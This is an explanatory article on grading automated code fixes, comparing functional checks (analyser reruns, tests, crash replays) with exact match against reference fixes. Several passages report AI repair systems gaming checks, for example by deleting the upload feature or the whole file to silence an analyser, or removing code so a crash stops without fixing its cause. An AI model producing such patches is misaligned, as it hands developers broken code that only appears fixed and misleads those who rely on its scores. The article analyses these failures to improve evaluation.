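# Functional correctness and exact match as metrics for automated code fixing

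## How programs fix code automatically, and how their fixes are graded

In automated program repair, a software system takes a program with a known fault and produces a change to its source code that should remove the fault. Researchers were building such repair systems before language models could write code, and companies now sell them. Anyone who builds, buys or studies one wants to know how often its fixes are right. Paying an engineer to read every fix is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually run automatic checks on the repaired program or compare the fix with one that a developer wrote for the same fault.

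### Bugs, patches and reference fixes

A bug is a fault in source code that makes a program do something its developers did not intend, such as crash or expose a private file. A bug that an attacker can exploit is also a vulnerability. A patch is a set of removed and added lines of code that a person or a program proposes as a fix. Developers store each change to a project as a commit. In many projects, a patch first becomes a pull request, a request that a colleague review and merge the change.

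Static analysers, test suites, crashes and user complaints all reveal bugs. A static analyser is a program that reads source code without running it and raises an alert where it finds a pattern that looks faulty. It can miss real bugs and raise alerts about harmless code. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a failing test points to a bug. The flagged issue is the defect, from any of these sources, that a repair system has to fix.

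A reference fix is a known fix for a given issue, usually the one a developer wrote. Good ones are hard to collect. In *DeepCode AI Fix*, Berabi, Gronskiy and colleagues (2024) describe a repair system built around Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser. They needed reference fixes both to train the system and to grade it, so they ran the analyser over six million commits to JavaScript projects on GitHub. They found about 380,000 pairs of file versions in which an alert was present before the commit and absent after it. People with coding and security experience then labelled candidates by hand, which produced a little over 5,000 examples. The manual work was necessary because an alert can disappear without a fix, for instance when someone deletes the feature.

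### A flaw in a file server

Berabi and colleagues illustrate their system with a small web server that accepts uploaded files and stores them in a folder called `www`, under whatever name the user supplies. The function at fault comes down to this:

```
function uploadFile(fileName) {
  dest = path.join("www", fileName);
  fs.createWriteStream(dest);
}
```

The first line of the body joins the folder name and the file name into one path, and the second opens a file at that path for writing. A name like `cat.png` causes no problem. But `../` in a path means "one folder up", so a user who supplies the name `../server.js` makes the server write outside `www`, possibly over its own code. The analyser detects this flaw, called path traversal, by tracing the file name from the user's request to the file system operation.

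The developer's fix adds one line, a call to `path.basename`, which discards everything in the name except its last part. `../server.js` becomes `server.js`, and the file lands in `www` where it belongs. (The same commit also changed an unrelated function call. Berabi and colleagues strip that out, so the reference fix here is the `path.basename` line alone.)

### From the alert to candidate patches

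A repair system usually works in three stages, which *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) calls fault localisation, patch generation and validation. Localisation means finding the lines to change. An analyser's alert largely identifies them, whereas a vague bug report may leave the system searching a whole project.

Generation has changed most over the years. GenProg, an early system, used genetic programming to try many small edits at suspicious places in the code. SemFix and Angelix turned the problem into logical constraints and solved for a repair that satisfied them. A large language model writes the new code as text, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of edits. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) notes that this freedom also creates a larger space of patches that look plausible but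 are wrong. It is also part of the reason fixes are hard to grade, since a model may solve the problem in a way nobody wrote down beforehand, while the correct output of a tool limited to twenty known repairs will often look like the developer's.

To fix the file server, the system of Berabi and colleagues first shrinks the file by deleting pieces and rerunning the analyser after each attempt, keeping a deletion only if the alert is still there. This leaves the code that matters for the flaw, and across their data it cut the median file from 878 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to 79. The model receives the short version with the name and description of the issue, and writes a repaired short version. A merging step carries the edits back into the full file, and the analyser runs again on the result. The model can produce several patches for one issue, and *k* is the number of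 patches. Pass@k counts an issue as solved if any of the *k* patches passes the check, and ExactMatch@k counts it as solved if any of them matches the reference fix.

So *k* matters a great deal when reading a score. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 systems in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* and found that *k* ranged from 1 to 5,000 on Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. They grouped the systems by the main source of their repair ability: 21 rely on a model trained further for repair, 17 on a well-constructed prompt, 15 on a fixed workflow around the model, and 13 on an agent, which is a model that chooses its own next step.

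GitHub's products show the shift from prompting a model to using an agent. GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* describes the first version, which sent the model the affected code and a description of the alert, and asked for "before" and "after" versions of the snippets to change. Ordinary software then corrected small errors, such as wrong indentation or slightly wrong line numbers. The current version, which GitHub announced in July 2026 in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview*, is an agent. It explores the relevant files, writes a fix, reruns the analysis, tries again if necessary, and opens a draft pull request for a person to review. Generating a fix typically takes two to four minutes.

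In such a loop, the check is part of the fixer. ChatRepair, one of the fixed workflows in the survey by Yang and colleagues, feeds the messages from failing tests back to the model and asks it to try again, for an average of nearly 22 rounds. This is reasonable, and developers work in much the same way. But a system that retries until an analyser's alert disappears will mostly deliver patches that pass that analyser. If an evaluator then grades the patches by rerunning the same analyser, a high score is weaker evidence that they are correct than it would be for a system that had only one try and never saw the result.

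### Four patches and their grades

Suppose that a repair system proposes four patches for the file server. Each version below replaces the body of the function.

```
// (a) the reference fix
fileName = path.basename(fileName);
dest = path.join("www", fileName);
fs.createWriteStream(dest);

// (b) the same fix with a different variable name
const safeName = path.basename(fileName);
dest = path.join("www", safeName);
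fs.createWriteStream(dest);

// (c) resolve the full path, check that it stays inside the folder
const root = path.resolve("www");
dest = path.resolve(root, fileName);
if (!dest.startsWith(root + path.sep)) throw new Error("outside www");
fs.createWriteStream(dest);

// (d) delete the line that writes the file
dest = path.join("www", fileName);
```

Patch (b) stores every upload where the reference fix would. Patch (c) also fixes the vulnerability, but the server then handles some file names differently. It rejects `../server.js`, whereas the reference fix would save the file as `server.js`. It also keeps the subfolder in `photos/cat.png`, whereas the reference fix would drop it. Both approaches are reasonable. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* advises developers to reduce the input to a plain file name if users need nothing more, and to resolve the path and check that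 it lies within a safe folder if users may name subfolders.

Patch (d) removes the vulnerability by removing the upload feature, so nobody can write outside `www`. Berabi and colleagues point out that deleting any one statement from the shortened program would remove the alert but badly break the program's functionality.

A functional check is any automatic procedure that determines whether the flagged issue is gone and nothing new is broken. Berabi and colleagues use the analyser to check both conditions, requiring that the alert disappear and that no new alert appear. When GitHub evaluated its first version, it also required that the patch cause no syntax errors and leave the outcome of every test in the project unchanged. Exact match ignores behaviour and compares the patched code with the reference fix. The table compares the analyser alone with a stricter check that adds one test, which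 uploads `cat.png` as a user and looks for the file in `www`.

| Patch | Analyser alone | Analyser and upload test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) reference fix | passes | passes | yes |
| (b) different variable name | passes | passes | no |
| (c) path stays inside the folder | passes if the analyser recognises the safeguard | passes if the analyser recognises the safeguard | no |
| (d) writing line deleted | passes | fails | no |

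Patch (c) needs the condition because an analyser checks for safeguards on a list instead of determining from first principles that a path is safe. GitHub's *Module TaintedPath* documents such a list for CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, and the list includes a check that one path lies inside another. An analyser without that entry would still raise the alert, so a sound fix would fail.

Patch (d) fails only if somebody wrote the right test. When GitHub assembled its evaluation set of more than 1,400 alerts, it kept only alerts in code that the project's tests run. That helps, but a test can run a line without checking what the line did. For example, patch (d) might pass a test that sends an upload but never checks for the file.

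Both grades are easy to compute, but they can disagree on patches (b), (c) and (d). Exact match fails both the patch that renames a variable and the one that deletes the feature, while the analyser alone may pass all four patches. Berabi and colleagues suggest treating the pass rate as an upper bound and the exact-match rate as a lower bound for some "true" metric. On security alerts that depend on the flow of data through a program, which include path traversal, their best system passed the check for 81.6% of issues when it had five attempts, and matched the reference fix for 20.3%. So for at least six issues in ten, some patch satisfied the analyser but none matched the developer's code. The two percentages don't show whether most of those patches resemble (b) and (c), which would make the system very good, or (d), which would make it dangerous to use.

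### Who relies on these scores

Researchers use such scores to rank systems, and the ranking can depend on the check. *PatchBench* (2026) compared 11 agents on 213 vulnerability-patching tasks. On a basic check that the original crashing input no longer crashed the program, four agents had similar pass rates, between 96.2% and 98.1%. On a fuller check of security and behaviour, the same four solved between 42.3% and 59.2% of the tasks.

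Companies that deploy fixers use the scores to decide what to build and release. GitHub reran its automatic evaluation as it revised its prompts and processing steps, and tripled its success rate. It also periodically checked the automatic grades by hand. Meta has used both kinds of grade for a system that turns code reviewers' comments into patches. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) counted both exact matches with the patches that engineers had written and patches that compile, raise no analyser warnings and pass all tests. On a benchmark of 206 examples, Meta's best model matched the engineer's patch 68% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

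A person usually reviews a patch after it is scored and before it is released. *AI-powered patching* (Keller and Nowakowski, 2024) describes an early system at Google that sent its patches to human reviewers and fixed 15% of the bugs found during unit tests by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for errors. In an interview by Zorz (2026), *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch*, Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at GitHub, says GitHub is responsible for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and customers decide what to merge. That division is reasonable, but customers may well read a patch less suspiciously because it has already passed the automatic check.

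AI laboratories also report repair scores as evidence of how well a new model can program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, observe that the field judges a new model by the share of issues it "resolves" on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub projects. They add that model developers increasingly train the next model on attempts that passed a benchmark's check. If a patch like (d) wrongly passes the check, it inflates the current score, and the next model is trained on it as an example of good work.

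## Functional correctness: the issue is gone and nothing new is broken

A functional check has to establish that the flagged issue is gone and that the rest of the program is no worse than before. The first is usually manageable, since an evaluator knows where the issue was and what symptoms it caused. The second is much harder because a patch often changes a few dozen lines in a project of several hundred thousand, and anything that depends on those lines could break.

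### The Pass@k formula

Berabi and colleagues, who check patches by rerunning a static analyser, define the pass rate as follows:

```
Pass@k = (1/N) · Σ max [ DoesFix(p, C, ℓ, I) ∧ NoNewIssues(p | C) ]
```

The sum runs over the N flagged issues in the test set. For each issue, the maximum runs over the k patched versions of the code, p₁ to pₖ, that the model produced. The other symbols mean:

- C is the original code, I is the type of issue, and ℓ is the line where the analyser reported it.
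- DoesFix is 1 if the analyser no longer reports that issue in the patched code p, and 0 if it still does. The line matters because a file can contain the same type of issue in several places, and a patch for one of them shouldn't earn credit for another.
- NoNewIssues is 1 if p contains no issue that C didn't already have.
- ∧ means "and", so the bracket is 1 only if both conditions hold for the same patch.

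Both conditions require code that parses, so a patch with a missing bracket scores 0. Suppose that a system writes three patches for each of four issues:

| Issue | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alert gone, nothing new | alert gone, nothing new | alert remains | yes |
| 2 | alert gone, new alert | alert remains, nothing new | alert gone, new alert | no |
| 3 | does not parse | alert remains | alert gone, nothing new | yes |
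| 4 | alert remains | alert remains | does not parse | no |

Pass@3 is 2/4, or 50%. Pass@1, which counts only the first patch for each issue, is 25%. Issue 2 counts as unsolved because no single patch both removes the old alert and avoids a new one.

The result also depends on which code the analyser checks. Berabi and colleagues' models repair a shortened version of the file, and a merging step then applies the edits to the full file. For issues that span several functions, such as a call that doesn't fit the function's signature, one model's fixes passed 87.6% of the time on the shortened version and 77.4% on the merged file. They report results for the merged file, which is the right choice because that is the file a developer gets.

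### Any of k attempts

The number of attempts allowed, k, can change which model ranks higher. On security alerts that depend on the flow of data, GPT-4 produced a passing fix for 74.7% of issues with one attempt, while the Mixtral model fine-tuned by Berabi and colleagues did so for 41.9%. With five attempts, Mixtral was ahead, 81.6% to 79.7%.

Part of the reason is probably how the two models' attempts were generated. Mixtral's came from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable outputs and so returns different texts. GPT-4's were sampled randomly at temperature 0.2, which tends to produce very similar outputs, and five nearly identical patches are only slightly more likely to include a correct fix than one.

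Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, observed the same effect in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. For one version of the model, a temperature of 0.2 was best with a single attempt and 0.8 was best with a hundred, because a higher temperature gives more varied samples and only one of them has to succeed.

Their paper also contains the version of the metric that most work on code generation uses, usually written in lower case as pass@k. Earlier work had generated k samples per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Chen and colleagues found that this score can vary a lot from run to run. They instead generate a larger number of samples n (200 in their experiments), count the c samples that pass, and calculate

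```
pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k) ]
```

choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a items. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples in which every sample fails.

For example, suppose a model writes ten patches for one issue and three of them pass. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 of those groups contain only failing patches, so pass@5 for this issue is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The any-of-k method would use a single group of five and give either 1 or 0. A simpler formula uses the single-attempt pass rate of 0.3 and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased and gives values that are too low on average.

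If n equals k, their formula gives 1 when any sample passes and 0 when none does, which is what Berabi and colleagues compute. This is reasonable for beam search, which isn't random and so has no random variation to average out. When a model samples patches at random, an n larger than k gives a steadier estimate from the same test set.

### Rerunning the analyser

Chen and colleagues call code functionally correct if it passes a set of unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of code, such as a function. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. That is not many, but to pass them the code must at least run and return the right answers.

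Berabi and colleagues stretch the same term to cover a check that never runs the program. Their analyser looks for 156 kinds of issue, so a pass means that it no longer finds the old issue and finds no new one of those kinds. A program can pass even if it no longer does its job. In one of their examples, the shortened version of a small web server still uses a variable called `options`, although the shortening step has deleted the line that defines it. The program can't run in that state, yet the analyser still finds the security flaw in it. Presumably the analyser could also confirm that a flaw is gone from a program that can't run.

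The condition against new alerts is still worth having, because a check for only the original weakness would miss any that the fix introduces. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of getting five language models to write more secure code, and scanned the output with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser. Removing some weaknesses introduced others in the same code. The new ones were mostly improper input validation, often in code that the model had added to clean up the input.

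However, a system can meet both conditions by deleting all the code. An empty JavaScript file parses and contains no alerts, so the old alert is gone and there are no new ones. If DoesFix means only that the analyser no longer detects the issue, a system that answers every alert with an empty file has a Pass@k of 100%. Berabi and colleagues use deleting all the code as their example of how a system could exploit that definition. They describe their own engine as much more advanced, though still fallible in corner cases.

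A model trained on carelessly chosen examples would also learn to delete code. Berabi and colleagues sampled commits after which an alert had disappeared, 50 for each of five categories of issue, and checked by hand what the developer had done. For data-flow security alerts, 4% of the commits contained a good fix, while in 78% the developer had deleted or refactored the code. Most of these developers were probably not trying to fix the alert, so the 4% figure doesn't estimate how often a repair system's passing patches are correct. But it does show that an alert's disappearance is weak evidence of a good fix when the reason it disappeared is unknown.

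### Running the tests

Tests run the program, so they can detect many of the failures that an analyser can't. The best-known example is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests in the changed test files, once without the developers' fix and once with it, and sorted them by outcome:

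- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. They check that the issue is gone, and every problem in the benchmark has at least one.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions. They check that nothing new is broken.

This left 2,294 problems. A model receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix, but not the tests. To grade the model's patch, the benchmark's software restores the old version of the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the test files. The patch succeeds only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the results counts as failed, and so does a patch that the software can't apply. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that even one failed test makes the whole attempt unsuccessful.

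How strict the all-or-nothing rule is in practice depends on the tests. The median problem has one fail-to-pass test, so the claim that the issue is gone often depends on a single test. The median problem also has 51 pass-to-pass tests to check for new breakage, while the average project has 438,000 lines of code outside its tests.

All of these tests also come from the files that the developers changed in their pull request. If a patch breaks a feature whose tests are in another file, the grading software never runs the test that would have failed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that leaving out the other test files noticeably inflates scores, and recommends running all of a project's tests by default, except those that check things like coding conventions. Even the full suite won't catch a patch that breaks behaviour no test covers.

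SWE-bench Verified uses the same grading rule on a smaller set of problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewers for each. They rated how clear the issue description was and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any reviewer reported a serious defect, and chose 500 of those that remained. The review dealt mainly with unfair failures and did not add tests, so a wrong patch that passed a problem's original tests would usually pass in the Verified version too.

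Evaluators also have to stop a model from seeing the answer or changing the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research organisation runs the benchmark without network access and removes the project's later history, where the model could otherwise read the developers' fix. Epoch also tells the model not to modify the tests, since the original ones will decide the grade. It uses 484 of the 500 problems, because 16 don't run reliably on its machines.

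Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests reject correct fixes and models had seen some of the fixes in training.

### Replaying the crash

Many security bugs come with an input that triggers them. It may be a proof of concept that a researcher wrote to demonstrate the vulnerability, or a file from a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. To check a patch, an evaluator runs the patched program on the same input and sees whether the crash or attack still happens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, lists several systems that validate patches by rerunning a known exploit.

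Replaying the input that triggered the issue gives more direct evidence of a fix than an analyser's warning disappearing, but it tests only that input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass a replay, the project's tests and further fuzzing while the defect remains reachable by another route. For instance, a developer might add a guard at the line where the program crashed, although the bad value came from somewhere else and can still do damage there.

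A replay alone does not show whether the rest of the program works. A program that exits as soon as it starts, for example, will never crash on the input. Meta (2025) saw a milder form of this in work on AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for repairing crashes in C and C++ programs. Models sometimes stopped the crash by changing or removing code without fixing the cause.

Most benchmarks therefore combine the replay with ordinary tests. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, has an exploit test that must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, and a functional test suite that must pass on both. People checked by hand that each exploit test concerned the reported flaw, because a test of something else would inflate every system's score without anyone noticing. *PatchEval* (2025) also uses both security and functionality tests, for Go, JavaScript and Python. Only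 230 of its 1,000 vulnerabilities have an environment in which the tests can run, which suggests that this kind of check takes a lot of work to set up.

The combination can still miss a bad patch. *DeepDiff* (2026) describes one for a problem in CyberGym, a security benchmark. The patch contains an inverted condition, and the patched program rejects the crashing input there, before it reaches the limit it should have checked. The crash is gone, the program builds, and the project's tests pass because they either never reach the patched code or don't check the behaviour it affects. But the patch is wrong, because it also changes how the program treats other inputs.

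### What designers do about lost functionality

*DeepDiff* proposes that the patched program should behave the same way as the vulnerable one on every input the vulnerable one handles without crashing. An evaluator can then run both versions on many inputs and look for differences, without specifying the correct result for each input. AutoPatchBench similarly supplements its replay with further fuzzing and a comparison of the program's behaviour. *SoK* names two earlier repair systems, CrashRepair and PatchWeave, that compare versions by fuzzing.

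This is a good way to catch deleted features, since a missing feature changes behaviour a lot. It suits memory errors best, because a crash identifies the inputs on which behaviour should change. It suits other flaws less well. For example, when an attacker uploads `../server.js` to a file server with a path traversal flaw, the server writes the file without crashing. Under the rule as *DeepDiff* states it, this behaviour would be part of the standard, and a correct fix would count as a regression. To avoid this, someone would first have to specify which non-crashing inputs are attacks.

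*P2Patch* (2026) adds two human reviewers to its evaluation. They judge each patch independently using a fixed checklist, which includes unintended changes in function, weakened security logic, and deleted or bypassed tests. Reviewers can notice a lost feature that no test covers, but they are slow and expensive, which is largely why automatic checks exist. The repair system also searches for new attacks that get around its own patch, and every attack that works becomes a permanent requirement for the next version.

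### How GitHub defines a successful fix

GitHub's evaluation of its autofix product initially covered alerts from 63 CodeQL queries for JavaScript and TypeScript. For each alert, GitHub committed the generated fix to a copy of the project, then ran the CodeQL analyser and the project's tests. A fix succeeded only if it removed the alert, introduced no new alerts, produced no syntax errors and changed no test outcome.

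The set has since grown to over 2,300 test alerts, according to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, a description of its AI security features that lists the same conditions. GitHub applies every suggestion without edits before it runs the check.

Unlike SWE-bench, GitHub's evaluation has no fail-to-pass tests, because nobody has written a test for the vulnerability. Only the analyser checks whether the issue is gone, and the tests check only that existing behaviour still works. GitHub includes only alerts in code that the tests run, so a patch that deletes the code has at least some chance of failing. Using both checks is clearly better than using the analyser alone, but a patch can still pass both without removing the vulnerability. GitHub warns customers that a suggestion may fail to remove the vulnerability or may change what the program does, and that the system does not understand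 what the programmer intended.

### Filtering patches in deployment

A new bug has no reference fix to compare a patch with, so exact match can be computed only in evaluations. Many functional checks can also run in a finished product and discard bad patches before anyone sees them.

Rerunning an analyser is particularly convenient because it is fast. In Berabi and colleagues' system, one call to the analyser takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, while one of their models takes about 600 to write a patch. The system can therefore generate several patches, check them all and respond within a few seconds. GitHub likewise doesn't display suggestions that fail its internal testing.

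GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* explains that the newer, agent-based version of autofix reruns CodeQL with one particular set of queries. If the original alert came from a customer's own query or from the extended security set, the rerun can't confirm that the alert is gone.

Only some tests are available in deployment. A repair system can run a project's existing tests, and it can replay a crash if the bug report includes the input. But SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests come from the same pull request as the developers' fix, so they don't exist when the issue is new, and the system would have to write its own.

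Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting someone who already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. One of their models solved 77.5% of problems when any of 100 samples could count, but 44.5% when they submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. A user without the tests would get something closer to 44.5%.

When the check is an analyser, the user can use it to choose among patches. A product can generate five patches and show the first that passes, so its Pass@5 is the share of alerts for which it can show a patch. Pass@5 doesn't measure how many of those patches a developer should accept, and the analyser can't help decide that because every patch shown has already passed it.

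## Exact match: the same code as the reference fix

An evaluator who has the reference fix can compare the generated fix with it instead of running the analyser and the tests. The comparison is trivial, but deciding which differences to ignore is hard, and researchers use the name "exact match" for metrics that ignore different things.

### The ExactMatch@k formula

Berabi and colleagues define the exact-match rate as follows:

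```
ExactMatch@k = (1/N) · Σ max [ p = C′ ]
```

The formula works like the one for Pass@k, except that the bracket is 1 if the patched version p equals C′, the code after the reference fix, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system writes three patches for each of four issues, and only the third patch for the first issue matches. ExactMatch@3 is then 25%, and ExactMatch@1 is 0%.

The formula doesn't include the type of issue or the line where the analyser reported it, so an evaluator can compute the rate without knowing what was wrong with the original code.

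As with Pass@k, extra attempts helped Berabi and colleagues' fine-tuned Mixtral model more than they helped GPT-4. On security alerts about misused functions and settings, Mixtral matched the reference fix for 15.8% of issues with one attempt and 26.0% with five, while GPT-4 did so for 13.6% and 14.3%.

### How much code to compare

The unrelated change in the developer's commit for the file server replaced a call to `doBBB()` with `doXYZ()` in another function. If an evaluator compares whole files, a patch that adds only the `path.basename` line fails because it lacks this change, which a system fixing a path traversal flaw has no reason to make. The same patch matches if the evaluator compares only `uploadFile`. Berabi and colleagues strip unrelated edits from their reference fixes partly to avoid such failures.

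Smaller pieces of code are usually easier to match exactly. *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (Tufano, Watson and colleagues, 2018) treats each method (a function that belongs to a class) that a commit changed as a separate bug fix. *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair* (Cai and Jiang, 2025) does the same with each block of consecutive changed lines. A fix that changes three places can then become three test items, and a model gets credit for matching one of them even if the program needs all three.

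An exact-match check needs to compare where the added lines go as well as their text. A patch could add `fileName = path.basename(fileName);` below the line that builds `dest` instead of above it. The added text would be identical to the developer's, but the server would already have built the dangerous path, so the vulnerability would remain.

### Whitespace, comments and names

Evaluators often normalise the code before comparing it, which means removing differences they consider irrelevant. The table compares four patches for the file server with the reference fix at three levels of normalisation. The comparison covers only the function `uploadFile`. All four patches store every upload in the same place as the reference fix.

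| Patch | Exact text | Without whitespace and comments | Also with variable names numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference line | match | match | match |
| The reference line with a comment above it | no match | match | match |
| The reference line, with `fileName` renamed to `name` throughout the function | no match | no match | match |
| The cleaned name goes into a new variable, `safeName` | no match | no match | no match |

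In the last column, the evaluator numbers the variables of each version in order of first appearance, so `fileName` and `name` both become `VAR_1`. The `safeName` patch still fails because it uses two variables where the reference fix reuses one.

*RAP-Gen* (2023) points out that TFix, an earlier benchmark of JavaScript errors, rejected a predicted fix if it had one more space or line break than the developer's, although this doesn't affect whether a JavaScript program is correct. That is nearly always true, but a line break directly after `return` makes the function return nothing. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition, so an evaluator can't simply delete all whitespace.

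Tufano and colleagues also replace names with numbered placeholders such as `VAR_1` and `METHOD_1`, but mainly to keep their model's vocabulary small. Only 272 common names and values, such as `size` and `1`, stay as they are. They number the names in the faulty method first. If the fix needs a name that doesn't occur there, the system can't turn its placeholder back into a real name, so they drop the example unless the name is on the common list. They would probably drop a Java version of the `path.basename` fix, because the faulty function never mentions `basename`. Their dataset is therefore biased towards fixes that rearrange what is already in the method.

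### When the reference fix only has to contain the patch

*ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition. Its benchmark consists of 200 errors that stopped large C and C++ projects from compiling. A patch counts as an exact match if it makes the project compile and, ignoring whitespace and comments, every line it removes or adds is also removed or added in the developer's reference fix, even if the developer changed more.

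This rule suits their data because developers often mix a repair with other work in one commit. Li and colleagues narrow the reference fix to the relevant files, but those files can still contain unrelated edits. In the file server example, the rule would accept a patch with only the `path.basename` line even if the reference diff still included the unrelated change to `doXYZ()`.

But checking only that the developer's diff contains the patch can also accept an incomplete patch, such as one that changes only `doBBB()` to `doXYZ()`, or an empty one. In *ComBench*, the empty patch fails because the original project doesn't compile. The file server, however, runs despite its vulnerability, so requiring valid code would exclude neither patch.

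*ComBench* reports five exact matches but only four patches judged correct by manual analysis for Qwen3-32B working as an agent on OpenSSL, a cryptography library. At least one patch therefore counted as an exact match without being judged correct, which would be very strange if an exact match had to be identical to the developer's fix. The patch may have been incomplete, or someone may have made a mistake in judging or counting.

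### Why researchers adopted exact match

Exact match became popular when researchers began to train models on large collections of past fixes. Tufano and colleagues searched GitHub's public record from 2011 to 2017 for commit messages that suggested a bug fix. They kept 787,178 commits to Java projects and extracted about 2.3 million pairs of methods, each showing a method before and after the fix. They trained and tested on the shorter pairs, 58,350 of up to 50 tokens and 65,455 of between 50 and 100. Later papers call this dataset "Patches in the Wild".

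Running tests on this scale would have been very hard. Tufano and colleagues didn't even check whether their model's patches compiled, because they would have had to download thousands of projects, each as it stood at the time of the commit, and cope with different build systems. Comparing two texts requires none of that. They counted a bug as fixed if any of the model's k outputs equalled the developer's version:

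| Attempts (k) | Methods up to 50 tokens | Methods of 50 to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 13.1% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 28.6% |

Exact match also fits how such models learn. Drain, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Bug-Fixes Using Pretrained Transformers*, define the task itself as producing the same sequence of tokens as the developer. Their model, DeepDebug, reads a faulty method b and writes a fixed method one token at a time. It assigns the developer's version c, with tokens c₁ to cₘ, the probability

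```
P(c | b) = P(c₁ | b) · P(c₂ | b, c₁) · … · P(cₘ | b, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)
```

Training adjusts the model to increase the average logarithm of this probability, P(c | b), over the training examples. P(c | b) is also the probability that a single patch sampled from the model is an exact match. Exact match therefore measures, on new bugs, almost the same quantity that training optimizes.

Drain and colleagues also preferred exact match because they distrusted tests. They recall that GenProg, an early repair system, had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs, and that a later study found 53 of those fixes merely satisfied the tests. They call reproducing the developer's fix a "more stringent criterion".

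Exact match is stringent, but a model can still do fairly well with simple edits. DeepDebug matched the developer's fix on 18.7% of the short methods in "Patches in the Wild" and 11.4% of the longer ones, and about two-thirds of its matches only deleted code. Since the developer had deleted the same code, these matches aren't cases of deleting a feature to silence an analyser, but they are little evidence of whether the model can write a repair. Drain and colleagues therefore report other fixes separately, with a rate of 6.2% on the short methods.

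They also found that replacing names with placeholders could raise or lower the score. A small network they retested matched 17.0% of the short methods with placeholders and 9.2% with the real names. A larger model did better with the real names, 14.6% against 11.1%, presumably because it could use what the names mean. Exact-match rates from two papers on this dataset are hard to compare unless both papers treat names the same way.

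*DeepDebug* (Drain, Clement and colleagues, 2021), which came out a month later with the same lead author, graded fixes by running tests. Its Python model fixed 68% of the bugs in the paper's own benchmark on the first attempt, and 75% when it also received traces from the failing runs, which record the function calls that led to an error. The language and the bugs were different, so the jump from 18.7% doesn't measure the effect of changing the metric. But the traces do illustrate an advantage of running code, which can give the model information about the failure as well as grade the fix.

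### TFix reports two numbers

In *TFix*, Berabi, He and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to repair 52 types of JavaScript error found by ESLint, a popular static analyser. They measured both exact match and "error removal", for which they reran ESLint on the result. They reported that the system fixed the error in 67% of cases.

The code published with the paper shows that exact match is easier to reproduce than error removal. eth-sri's *TFix*, a repository from a research group at ETH Zurich, includes scripts for computing exact match but leaves error removal for a future release because it involves "other complex logics", such as calling ESLint. Users are also warned to install the same version and configuration of ESLint, since the reported errors can otherwise differ. Once the normalisation rules are fixed, comparing two texts gives the same result on any machine.

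Later work changed how the TFix score is calculated. The original score was a plain average over the 52 error types, so according to *RAP-Gen* a type with 111 examples counted as much as one with 6,381. The dataset also contained duplicates, and *RAP-Gen* also reports results without them. In its experiments, error removal and exact match were well aligned, which suggests that exact match, the easier metric to compute, was a decent guide to which model was better on these mostly simple errors.

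The gap between the pass rate and the exact-match rate can widen on harder issues. In 2024, Berabi and colleagues tested the TFix approach on their newer dataset. With one attempt, it passed the analyser for 41.2% of the simplest alerts, such as missing tags and duplicate variable names, and matched the reference fix for 34.0%. On security alerts about misused functions and settings, the pass rate was almost the same, 43.0%, but the exact-match rate was only 10.8%. Either more of the passing patches were wrong or there were more ways to write a correct one, and we can't tell which from these percentages.

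### Why longer fixes match less often

A developer writing a fix makes many choices that don't affect whether it works, such as whether to reuse a variable, what to call a new one, how to word an error message, and which of two independent checks to put first. Suppose a fix involves n such choices, and the model's output matches the developer's choice on each with probability q. If the choices are independent, the probability of matching all of them is qⁿ.

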